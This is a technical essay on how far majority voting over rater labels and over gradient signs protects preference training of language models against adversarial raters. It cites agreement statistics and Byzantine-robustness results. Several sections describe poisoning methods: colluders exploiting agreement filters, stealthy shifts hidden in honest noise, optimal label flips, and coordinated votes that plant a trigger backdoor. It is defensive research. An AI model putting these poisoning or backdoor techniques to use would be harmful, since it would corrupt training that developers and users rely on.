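Developers rarely know p, because most comparisons have no answer key. They often know how frequently two raters agree. If both are right with probability p and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

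agreement a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the contractors who supplied its training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that supplied none agreed 77.3% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which tests an automated way of producing preference data, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle private information, reports 78.1% agreement.

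| Source | Agreement | Implied p | Limit on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, training raters | 72.6% | 0.84 | 40% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, other raters | 77.3% | 0.87 | 42% |
| *TaP*, human raters | about 80% | 0.89 | 44% |
| *PrivacyAlign* | 78.1% | 0.87 | 43% |

These limits assume that every comparison is equally hard, so they are too high for the hard ones. Suppose honest raters are always right on half the comparisons and right 60% of the time on the rest. They agree with each other 76% of the time overall, so the formula gives a limit of 42%. The true limit on the harder half is 17%, and an attacker who can choose which comparisons to target will choose from that half.

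Even a single rater is less consistent on close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If p is the chance that someone reports their own settled view, those two rates imply that a majority vote can tolerate at most about 41% and 29% adversarial raters, respectively. The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

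Some data doesn't fit the formula. MultiPref is a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of about 10,000 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, but independent errors on a two-way choice can't push disagreement above 50%. Ties probably explain much of the disagreement. Raters could call the answers equal, and *ResponseRank* (2025) counted ties as 26% of the labels in a slightly reduced version of the dataset. A panel of two also has no majority when its members disagree, so the label then depends on some arbitrary rule.

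Published agreement rates can also partly reflect how developers filtered the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), agreement before filtering was 0.489 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The developers then kept the three most similar judgments of each comparison and dropped comparisons where even those three were far apart, which raised the figure to 0.843. Dropping near-ties as well raised it to 0.878.

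In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same filter on a larger dataset with three to five raters per comparison. If three of five raters collude and give identical answers, the filter keeps their judgments and may discard both honest ones. The colluders would also win a plain vote, but the 3–2 split would be visible, whereas the filtered record would then show perfect agreement. The developers also removed any comparison on which at least one rater said that neither answer was valid. A single rater could use this rule to delete honest comparisons that would hinder an attack.

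Honest errors that lean in one direction are also a problem, because the formula assumes that p is above one half everywhere. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* documents how unstable individual ratings can be. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

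On prompts where the verdict depends on which honest raters are on the panel, a few adversaries could decide the outcome. Where p is below one half, a larger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely. Screening raters is not straightforward either, because demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. The study leaves open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

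### Raters who make the same mistakes

Additional votes help only to the extent that raters make independent errors, and AI raters often don't. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so counting both votes would have been close to counting one vote twice.

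A common summary of this problem is the effective number of votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ on preference data with known reference answers. Their main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each with two prompts. The average correlation was 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective votes. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, which gives 1.4 effective votes.

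The effective number measures how much averaging reduces random variation and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, but accuracy also fell short of what independent judges would achieve. On 400 general comparisons, the three leading judges were right 92% of the time individually and 93.3% by majority, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would reach about 98% by majority. On 300 safety comparisons, accuracy was 71% individually and 68% by majority, while independent judges would reach about 80%.

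Shared errors also inflate estimates of p based on agreement. Judges with 71% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.60, as on the safety comparisons, agree about 84% of the time. The agreement formula then gives p = 0.91 and a limit of 45% on adversaries. With the true accuracy, the limit would be 30%, and even that assumes independent errors. For the same reason, the agreement of more than 90% among AI raters in *TaP* is weak evidence that they were right.

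Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar pattern when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority of 100 human judgments served as the correct answer. Nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached a correct majority about 94% of the time. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. On pairwise preferences, the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

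Mixing strong and weak judges reduces the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes on the general comparisons rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and majority accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of three leading models was still more accurate. Measured correlation can also fall while majority decisions become less reliable, if errors are concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges.

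An attacker who writes the candidate answers could exploit errors that raters share, without controlling any rater. A phrasing that makes one AI judge prefer a bad answer is likely to work on several others, and the majority then picks the bad answer even though α = 0.

### The price of repeated labels

At p = 0.75, a single honest label is right 75% of the time. A majority vote of three honest labels is right 84% of the time, a vote of five 90% and a vote of nine 95%. Using nine raters instead of one therefore cuts the error rate to a fifth, at nine times the cost. A developer with a fixed budget gives up eight new comparisons for each one that nine raters judge.

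Many developers collect one label each on more comparisons rather than several labels each on fewer. The InstructGPT project had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor "for cost reasons". The contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once, which produced 6 to 36 comparisons. A hostile contractor could therefore supply 36 labels in a single ranking, with no second label on any of those comparisons. To imitate typical practice, *ResponseRank* trains on one randomly chosen label of the four that MultiPref has for each comparison.

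Few public datasets have enough labels per comparison for a vote, and fewer still also record who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* notes that PRISM, a collection of conversations with raters from many countries, has one participant per conversation, so no two people judge the same item. One source dataset for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) likewise has a single rater for most comparisons. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) released 233,319 comparisons from five countries, and at least ten people judged the same answers for about 2,600 of the prompts. HelpSteer3-Preference is an exception, with at least three judgments for each of its 40,476 comparisons and more than 6,400 raters in total.

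### Reward models trained on majority labels

Even if the majority vote on each comparison is correct, training on those votes must still produce a sensible reward model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this step in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting rules. They considered a setting where every rater ranks all of several answers to one prompt.

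If the developer pools all the labels and fits a Bradley–Terry model, the rewards rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the sum, over every other answer, of the share of raters who prefer it to that answer. If the developer trains on one majority label per pair, the rewards follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others each one beats by majority. Xiao and colleagues proved that training on majority labels is Condorcet consistent, meaning that an answer that beats every other by majority gets the highest reward. This training is also majority consistent, meaning that an answer that more than half of the raters rank first gets the highest reward.

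The choice between pooled and majority labels can matter when some raters are adversarial. Suppose three honest raters rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and two adversaries who want B to win report B, C, A. With pooled labels, A gets a 0.6 share of the votes against each rival, for a total of 1.2. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, for a total of 1.4, so B receives the highest reward. With majority labels, A beats both rivals 3–2 and receives the highest reward. In this example, falsely ranking A last helps the adversaries only when labels are pooled.

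However, the theorem applies to the recorded votes and does not account for adversaries. If a third rater joins the attack, B beats both rivals and the theorem guarantees B the highest reward. Xiao and colleagues also proved that ordinary training on exactly one label per pair is Condorcet consistent, and they offer this as a reason RLHF works well in practice. They call this consistency "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of second labels. It does not protect against adversarial raters, because a single rater decides the majority on each pair.

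The proof also assumes that the reward model can give each answer any score, independently of all other answers, but real reward models share parameters across answers and prompts. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Micha, 2025) finds that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, fitting a Bradley–Terry model can fail to reproduce a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, and can place one answer below another that every rater considers worse. A more elaborate rule based on Copeland avoids both failures. Shared parameters also let false labels on one comparison change the scores of similar answers in others, so an attacker who wins a few votes can affect comparisons where the honest raters won.

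Voting also discards the size of the majority. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, trained reward models on MultiPref with either majority labels or all individual labels. When no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for the model trained on all labels. The model trained on majority labels was more confident even when most raters had called a tie, at 66% compared with 58%.

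This loss of detail changes where an attack is effective. If five of nine raters prefer A, training on all nine labels settles at a reward difference of 0.22, and switching one vote moves it to −0.22. With a majority label, the same switch changes the label from +1 to −1. If honest raters would decide a comparison 9–0, switching one vote has no effect on the majority label.

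## Majority vote on the signs of gradients

A vote on labels needs several raters for every comparison, and many developers pay for only one. A vote on gradients lets each rater judge different comparisons, because the raters vote on whether each of the model's parameters should go up or down. Researchers developed the method for networks of machines, and the theorems and experiments on it concern machines, not raters.

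### One step of the algorithm

*signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) described the standard form of the method. At each step, every machine computes a gradient from a random batch of its data and sends a server only the sign of each entry. For each parameter, the server adds up the signs and sends back the sign of the total. All machines then move that parameter by a fixed amount η in the opposite direction, because the loss rises in the direction of the gradient. Sending one bit per parameter instead of the usual 32 also cuts communication by a factor of 32.

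Suppose five machines train a model with three parameters, and the fifth machine is hostile.

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.05 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.02 |
| Machine 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Machine 4 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Machine 5 (hostile) | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| Average of the honest four | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Average of all five | −19.44 | 19.84 | −19.98 |
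| Majority sign | + (4 to 1) | − (3 to 2) | + (3 to 2) |

The hostile machine flips the sign of the average for every parameter. The majority vote still gives the correct sign for all three, because an entry of −100 counts the same as an entry of −0.02. With η = 0.01, parameters 1 and 3 fall by 0.01 and parameter 2 rises by 0.01.

However, the vote on parameter 3 is fragile. If machine 4 had computed −0.01 instead of 0.01, the hostile vote would have decided the result. Parameter 3 also moves as far as parameter 1, although its gradient is 35 times smaller. Weak gradients therefore have as much effect as strong ones, and they are the easiest for an attacker to reverse.

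### What the proofs assume

Bernstein and colleagues make four assumptions. The loss has a lower bound. It is smooth, meaning that a constant Lᵢ limits how fast the gradient changes for parameter i. Each machine's gradient is correct on average, with noise whose standard deviation is at most σᵢ for parameter i. Finally, the noise has a single peak and is symmetric around the true gradient.

The assumption that each gradient is correct on average also implies that all honest machines estimate the same true gradient. The owner of a data centre can arrange this by distributing the training data at random. Raters with different preferences violate the assumption, even if comparisons are assigned to them at random.

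An honest machine sends the right sign more often than the wrong one if the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The margin depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S, which is the size of the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Bernstein and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong sign is at most 1/2 − S/(2√3) when S is below about 1.15, and at most 2/(9S²) above that. With S = 1, an honest machine has at least a 79% chance of sending the right sign. With S = 0.1, the guarantee falls to 53%. If the noise is skewed, most honest machines can send the wrong sign even with no adversary present.

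The researchers checked this assumption while training ResNet-18, an image classifier, on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The noise was close to symmetric with a single peak for three randomly chosen parameters. This is weak evidence that the assumption holds for language models trained on preferences, where nobody seems to have checked it.

### Adversaries who cannot see the gradient

The 2018 theorem covers what Bernstein and colleagues call blind multiplicative adversaries. Each adversary computes its gradient correctly, then multiplies each entry by a number chosen before seeing that gradient. It can enlarge the gradient, scramble its signs or reverse it. Since only signs reach the server, enlarging the gradient has no effect, and the most harmful choice is to reverse every sign.

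Let M be the number of machines and K the number of steps, with each machine using a batch of K examples at every step. Each machine then uses N = K² examples in total. If α is below one half, the theorem guarantees that

(average gradient size)² ≤ (4/√N) × [ ‖σ‖₁ / ((1 − 2α)√M) + √(‖L‖₁ × (f₀ − f\*)) ]²

Here the gradient size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, ‖σ‖₁ and ‖L‖₁ are the sums of the σᵢ and Lᵢ, and f₀ − f\* is the starting loss minus its lower bound. The right-hand side shrinks as N grows, so training approaches a point where the gradient is zero.

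Adversaries affect only the noise term, which they multiply by 1/(1 − 2α), where α is the fraction of machines that are adversarial. This factor is 1.25 when 10% of machines are adversarial, 1.67 at 20%, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. Because the noise term also contains 1/√M, where M is the number of machines, keeping it constant with 40% adversaries takes 25 times as many machines as with none.

The factor arises because the adversaries are blind. Like raters who invert their own noisy judgments, they sometimes send the right sign by mistake. The vote therefore favors the right sign for every α below one half, as long as p, the chance that an honest sign is right, is above one half. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries who cooperate and are not blind could control the vote.

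The theorem has two limits that matter for raters. First, it requires large batches of fresh data. For 1,000 steps, each machine needs 1,000 new examples per step, or a million per machine, and no human rater labels a million comparisons. Second, the theorem does not determine where training ends up among the points where the gradient vanishes. A model with a hidden backdoor could be such a point, so training could converge in this sense even if an attack succeeded.

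### Adversaries who know the gradient

*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) extended the guarantee to adversaries who know the true gradient, see what every honest machine sends, and collude. Their most damaging strategy is to send the opposite of the true sign for every parameter, so they never vote correctly by accident, as blind adversaries sometimes do.

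Their theorem guarantees convergence if α < 1 − 1/(2p), the same limit that applies to informed adversaries in a vote on labels. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2019) had already given a condition of this form for large numbers of machines. The noise term in the 2025 theorem has (1 − α)p − 1/2 in its denominator, so the bound grows without limit as α approaches the threshold. The numerator differs between the theorem and its proof, which affects the stated speed of convergence but not the threshold.

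The formula is concave in p, so the tolerated share rises more and more slowly as p grows, not linearly as Mengoli and colleagues write. Raising p by 0.1 adds 17 percentage points to the limit if p starts at 0.5, but only 6 if it starts at 0.9, so the same improvement in accuracy gives much more protection when votes are very noisy.

### Why the tolerance vanishes as gradients shrink

The value of p differs between parameters and changes during training. As the model improves, its gradients shrink while the noise remains, so S falls towards zero, p falls towards one half, and the limit 1 − 1/(2p) falls towards zero. Near the end of training, a small group of informed adversaries can decide the sign for most parameters.

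The table shows how large a gradient must be for the vote to be correct on average, if the noise is normally distributed and many machines vote. Gradient sizes are percentages of the standard deviation of the noise in a single example.

| Informed adversaries | Required p | Smallest safe gradient, batches of 64 | Smallest safe gradient, batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
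| 20% | 63% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 71% | 7.1% | 2.5% |
| 40% | 83% | 12.1% | 4.3% |

Below these gradient sizes, the adversaries win the vote on average. Larger batches help because averaging more examples reduces the noise in each machine's gradient. Blind adversaries impose no such minimum size, since the vote still favors the correct sign for any gradient size above zero.

Measurements by Bernstein and colleagues suggest that this problem starts early. When they trained ResNet-18 with batches of 128, every parameter's signal-to-noise ratio had fallen below 1.15 by about the fortieth pass through the data and stayed there. If the noise is normally distributed, a ratio of 1.15 gives p = 0.88 and a limit of 43%, so the limit for every parameter was below 43% from then on.

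Mengoli and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit small gradients, and note that researchers often use momentum to counter this. With momentum, each machine sends the sign of a running average of its recent gradients. If the average keeps 90% of its old value at each step and the noise is independent between steps, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 23% of its original value.

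### Tests on image classifiers

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, using seven machines. The hostile machines reversed the signs of their gradients. The model still learned when three of the seven machines (43%) were hostile, although training was slightly unstable until the learning rate was lowered. These attackers were blind, so the experiment supports the 2018 theorem but does not test the harder case of attackers that are not blind.

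In a second test, the researchers compared the vote with Multi-Krum, a rule by Blanchard and colleagues that discards the gradients furthest from the others. Seven machines trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Some attackers sent their gradient multiplied by −10, and others enlarged it tenfold and scrambled its signs. Multi-Krum requires the expected number of attackers to be set in advance, and with seven machines that number can be at most two. It failed badly with more than two attackers, while majority voting's accuracy declined more gradually.

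Training on ImageNet with majority vote finished about 25% sooner than ordinary distributed training, but the resulting model was slightly less accurate on new images, even without attackers.

Mengoli and colleagues tested colluding attackers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 27 machines and a small neural network. The attackers pooled their gradients, took a majority vote among themselves to estimate the true signs, and all sent the opposite signs. With batches of 64, training failed when more than 33% of the machines were attackers. At 48%, training failed with batches of 256 but succeeded with batches of 512.

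These results fit the theory, because larger batches raise p. In the 48% case, 13 machines were hostile and 14 honest, so whenever the attackers estimated a sign correctly, the majority was right only if all 14 honest machines were. The model could still learn because training tolerates many wrong votes on parameters that matter little. The attackers were also weaker than those in the theorem, since they had to estimate the true gradient from their own data. The researchers ran each setting only once, and classifying digits is an easy task.

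### Other rules for combining gradients

Several other rules limit the influence of hostile machines while keeping some information about the size of the gradients. Krum scores each gradient by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and uses the gradient with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring gradients. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the example with five machines, these rules give the following results.

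| Rule | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest average | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Krum, expecting one attacker | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end | 0.63 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

With an odd number of machines and no zero entries, the sign of the median is always the majority sign. The median and the sign vote therefore move exactly the same parameters in the wrong direction, but by different amounts. If 20% of machines are adversarial and the honest noise is normal, the attackers can shift the median by about 0.32 standard deviations, so a wrong step is small when the gradient is small. A wrong sign vote always moves the parameter by the full η.

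In clipping with momentum, the server keeps the previous combined gradient as a reference and moves any contribution that lies further than a set radius from it back to that radius. If a share α of the machines are attackers, they can shift the average by at most α times the radius in one step. The machines send running averages of their gradients instead of fresh gradients, so honest contributions lie closer together and the server can use a smaller radius.

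### Attacks that hide in honest noise

Rules that detect outliers are vulnerable to attackers who stay within the range of honest values. In the Little is Enough attack, the attackers estimate the honest average for each parameter and send a value a chosen number of standard deviations away from it. When S is below 1, moving one standard deviation is enough to reverse the sign, and many honest machines send similar values by chance.

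Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi compared two attacks on a model trained on CIFAR-10 with Multi-Krum, which was set to withstand 10% attackers. When 5% of the gradients came from attackers who pushed the model toward higher loss, the model still reached 63% accuracy. When 5% came from a Little is Enough attack, it reached only 15%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Small deviations can also build up over many steps. Suppose 20 of 100 machines always shift their gradient by one standard deviation in the same direction. The average then moves by 0.2 standard deviations at every step. After 100 steps, these shifts add up to 20 standard deviations, while the random errors of the 80 honest machines mostly cancel, leaving about 0.9. A server that checks each step separately would not detect anything unusual. Momentum makes a constant shift easier to detect because it reduces the noise from the honest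 machines.

Sign votes don't rely on detecting outliers, so an attacker has no reason to disguise its messages, and the server gets no warning of an attack. Every message consists of plus and minus signs, and an attacker's message can look like one from an honest machine with an unlucky batch.

All these attackers choose their gradients freely. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, studied an attacker much more like a rater, who can only change the labels on existing examples. At every step, the attacker calculates how far each flip would turn the combined gradient away from the honest direction, then makes the most damaging flips the budget allows. The researchers proved that, for simple linear classifiers and plain averaging, no other choice of flips does more damage in that step.

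The attack worked much better than random flipping on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the researchers report harm when only 5% of labels were false. It also worked against the median and the trimmed mean, where it damaged a small neural network almost as much as Little is Enough did. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi explain that the gradients resemble honest ones because the false labels are attached to genuine examples. They did not test a sign vote, but the sign of the median is the majority sign, so flips that reverse the median's sign for a parameter would also reverse the vote.

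For a fixed number of flips, attackers did more harm when they could choose from a larger set of examples. So a hostile rater who judges thousands of comparisons and falsifies a few could do more damage than one who judges only a few and falsifies them all, and would also agree with other raters more often. But the attacker in these experiments could see the model and choose new flips at every step, whereas a rater submits each label once, usually before training starts.

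Robust rules can be worse than a plain average when participants' data differ enough. Peng and colleagues proved that in this case the average has the best possible order of error against false labels, which robust rules do not always achieve.

### Redundancy for sign votes

Sohn and colleagues strengthen the sign vote by giving the same data to several machines. Each machine takes a majority vote over the gradient signs from its portions of data and sends the result to the server, which takes a second majority vote over the machines. They compare this to an election in which people vote at several polling stations and each station reports only its winner.

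The extra data makes each honest machine's vote more reliable, which raises p and moves the limit on informed adversaries towards one half. In one experiment, three of nine machines reversed their signs while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary sign vote reached 79% accuracy after 750 minutes and never reached 88%. When each machine handled two portions of data on average, the model reached 88% after 609 minutes. Sohn and colleagues also designed an assignment of data to machines that reproduces the honest majority exactly for any minority of hostile machines, but it requires 3.8 times the computation with one attacker among five machines.

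Redundancy is more expensive with raters than with machines because a second rater must be paid to judge the comparison again. The second rater may also make a different mistake, whereas a second machine that receives the same labelled data computes the same gradient and only uses more computing time.

### Treating each rater as a machine

To apply the method to preference training, a developer can treat each rater as one machine and compute a separate gradient from each rater's comparisons. A running count of the signs for each parameter is enough, so the developer doesn't have to store every rater's signs. At two bytes per count, the counts for a model with 7 billion parameters take up 14 gigabytes.

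This arrangement removes an advantage that false labels have in ordinary training. Suppose four honest raters and one hostile rater judge a comparison for which the model already has a reward difference of d = 3. Each honest label pushes d up by 0.05 and the false label pushes it down by 0.95, so d falls. In a sign vote, d rises because the honest raters outnumber the hostile one four to one.

A hostile rater is also weaker than a hostile machine, because the developer computes the gradient and the rater can influence it only through labels. A rater who labels 30 comparisons can produce at most 2³⁰, or about a billion, different gradients, while a hostile machine can send any pattern of signs across billions of parameters.

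A rater who reverses every label behaves much like a blind adversary. The two possible labels on a comparison push the model in opposite directions. At the start of DPO, the model is identical to its reference, so d = 0 for every comparison and the two pushes are equally strong. Reversing all the labels therefore reverses the rater's gradient exactly. Later in training, the two pushes differ in strength, so the reversal is no longer exact.

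This holds even if the rater knows every correct answer. Most of the noise in a rater's gradient may come from which comparisons the rater received, and knowing the answers doesn't remove that noise. The 2018 limit of one half is therefore probably a better guide than 1 − 1/(2p) for indiscriminate label flipping. The stricter limit is safer against an attacker who picks labels to promote one behaviour, because that attacker can vote more consistently on the parameters that affect it.

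### How many labels each rater needs

A rater's vote becomes more reliable with more labels. The table assumes that noise is normally distributed and that every step uses all of a rater's labels. It shows p, followed by the limit on informed adversaries, for two signal-to-noise ratios of a single comparison.

| Labels per rater | Ratio of 0.1 | Ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54%, limit 7% | 50%, limit 1% |
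| 10 | 62%, limit 20% | 51%, limit 2% |
| 100 | 84%, limit 41% | 54%, limit 7% |
| 400 | 98%, limit 49% | 58%, limit 14% |

No published measurements show which ratios are typical of preference data, but each rater in a large crowdsourced dataset may contribute few labels. HelpSteer3-Preference averages roughly 20 or 30 judgments per rater. A ratio of 0.01 would leave p only slightly above one half.

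Many raters can compensate for a low p if the adversaries only reverse their own labels. With p = 0.54 and 20% of such adversaries, 100 raters get the sign of a parameter's gradient right about 68% of the time, and 1,000 raters about 93%. These figures assume independent errors at each step, but the developer reuses the same labels throughout training, so a rater whose labels give a misleading gradient tends to repeat the same wrong vote.

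When each rater has one vote, a hostile rater with 1,000 labels has no more power than an honest rater with ten, but an attacker who opens many accounts can gain a full vote from each by labeling only a few comparisons. The developer could require a minimum number of labels per rater, which would raise p and make each fake account take more work.

Backdoors are a more serious weakness. Suppose some parameters affect only the response to a secret trigger. Honest raters' comparisons don't contain the trigger, so their votes on these parameters are close to coin flips. If 10 of 100 raters are attackers and all vote the same way, they win about 83% of these votes. With 100 attackers among 1,000 raters, they win more than 99.9%. Each win moves the parameter by the full η. Real models share parameters between behaviours, which may weaken the effect, but the 2018 theorem's tolerance of just under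 50% adversaries doesn't guarantee protection against this attack.

### When labels can do the work of gradients

Results about hostile machines would apply to raters directly if false labels could produce any gradient attack. The equivalence that Farhadkhani and colleagues proved for systems with a personal model for each user is of this kind. It holds under the following conditions:

- each user's loss is convex;
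- a user who supplies enough honest data always gets a personal model close to their real preferences, whatever data others supply;
- a penalty keeps the personal models near the shared one;
- the learning rate is constant, and the attacker's gradients settle down to a limit.

Under these conditions, an attacker can move the shared model to a target by sending gradients if and only if they can move it arbitrarily close to that target by supplying data.

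Logistic regression meets the conditions on the loss, as long as the examples are bounded and varied enough. This covers a simple form of preference learning in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, because the Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two answers. The proof also holds if the attacker only labels random comparisons, because enough of them, labelled according to a suitable false preference, have the same effect as comparisons the attacker writes.

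The number needed may be very large, but attackers who can craft their own examples need far fewer. In an experiment on MNIST, ten honest users supplied 60,000 labelled digits, and the attacker wanted the shared model to mistake every digit for the next one. The attacker succeeded with 2,000 artificial images, designed to be ones the classifier was least certain about, because labels on those images revealed the most about the attacker's chosen model. A rater who judges only the developer's comparisons can't craft such examples.

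The equivalence doesn't extend to sign votes as it stands, because the server in the theorem sums the users' gradients. Neural networks don't generally meet the theorem's conditions either. Different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour, so a user's preferred model doesn't correspond to a unique setting. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that the theory still applies if training changes only the last layer of a network.

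For whole neural networks, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi searched for images whose gradients imitate a chosen gradient attack. The imitation was imperfect, and the poisoned data did less harm overall than the original attacks, although some of it still made the model useless. The poisoned data also got past the aggregation rule Multi-Krum, which accepted 92% of the poisoned gradients when 1% of the data imitated the Little is Enough attack.

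The result most relevant to sign votes is for Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, because Bernstein and colleagues note that signSGD is the special case of Adam with no memory of earlier steps. Under Adam, the poisoned images slowed training but did not destroy the model. With 20% of the data imitating Little is Enough, the best accuracy fell from 67% to 62%, and the model reached its best accuracy after 22 passes through the data instead of 4. Limiting the size of each step may therefore protect neural networks from the worst damage, but this experiment did not include a vote between participants.

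### Sign votes in language-model training

Developers of language models have used sign votes mainly to reduce communication. The Lion training algorithm already reduces each update to signs, and in Distributed Lion the machines can combine these signs by majority vote. *Lion Cub* (2024) aims to reduce Distributed Lion's communication further and notes that sending all votes through one central server does not scale. In *SignMuon* (2026), eight machines exchange their signs directly while pre-training a language model, and variants of Adam, Lion and signSGD use the same vote. A four-to-four tie counts as a plus, and such ties would occur 27% of the time if the votes on a parameter were coin flips.

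Cai, Chen and Zhu (2025) did include attackers in *FeedSign*. Their method takes a single vote per step instead of one for each parameter. The server picks a random direction in which to change all parameters at once. Each participant checks whether a small step in that direction or in the opposite one gives it the lower loss, and sends the answer as one bit. The model then moves in the direction that the majority chose.

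Without attackers, the method trained OPT-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters, on 11 standard language tasks. Its scores averaged about 6 points below those of ordinary training on pooled data. The test with an attacker used OPT-125M, a model about a hundred times smaller, and five participants, one of which always reversed its vote. In this test, the sign vote scored higher than averaging on 10 of 11 tasks.

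That comparison is not quite fair, because the attacker in the averaging runs sent random numbers instead of a reversed value. On two tasks, the model trained by vote also scored below the untrained model. In a separate test with an image classifier and 25 participants, the vote tolerated one or two attackers, but training converged worse with three (12% of participants). A step in a random direction usually changes the loss only slightly, so honest votes are probably close to random, and attackers can then do harm even when their share is far below the 50% limit.

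None of these systems trained on preferences. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) claims to be the first theoretical analysis of DPO across many participants, and its guarantees cover convergence and cost. No published experiment appears to have used preference raters as the voters in signSGD, with or without adversaries. Such a test would need a dataset that identifies the raters and has many labels from each.

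Majority vote would also have to deal with raters who honestly disagree. *Vision Paper* (2026), on decentralised preference training, gives the example of a community that distrusts medical institutions and an attacker who spreads medical misinformation. Both can produce the same gradients, and the paper states that no existing method can tell them apart. It suggests comparing each participant's update with those of a few trusted participants and rejecting large deviations, but says this would make attacks harder without preventing them.

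## When honest raters disagree

An honest majority protects a sign vote only if most of its members agree on the sign. So far p has been the chance that an honest rater reports the correct sign, but the limit α < 1 − 1/(2p) also holds if p is the share of honest raters on the larger side of a sincere disagreement. The limit falls quickly as honest raters become more evenly split. If 60% of them prefer A, adversaries who make up more than 17% of a large panel can make B win.

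Some questions split people much more evenly. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment. If a large panel of raters split the same way, adversaries who made up about 1% of it could reverse the majority.

### A strong minority and an indifferent majority

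Bernstein and colleagues give an example in which signSGD tends to move a parameter the wrong way even without an adversary. A machine computes a gradient of +50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. The average is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1, so the parameter should fall. But the machine sends a minus sign 90% of the time, which is a vote to raise the parameter. A vote among nine such machines gets the sign right less than 0.1% of the time. As *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise in Non-Convex Optimization* (2025) explains, extra voters reduce the noise only if each one is wrong less than half the time.

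If the two values are random noise, larger batches solve the problem. A machine that averages ten independent gradients sends the right sign 65% of the time, because a single +50 outweighs nine −1s.

The same numbers can describe 100 raters, ten with a strong preference and 90 who lean slightly the other way. Larger batches don't help, because each rater's gradient reflects a settled view. More labels from the same rater only make that view clearer, and the 90 still outvote the ten.

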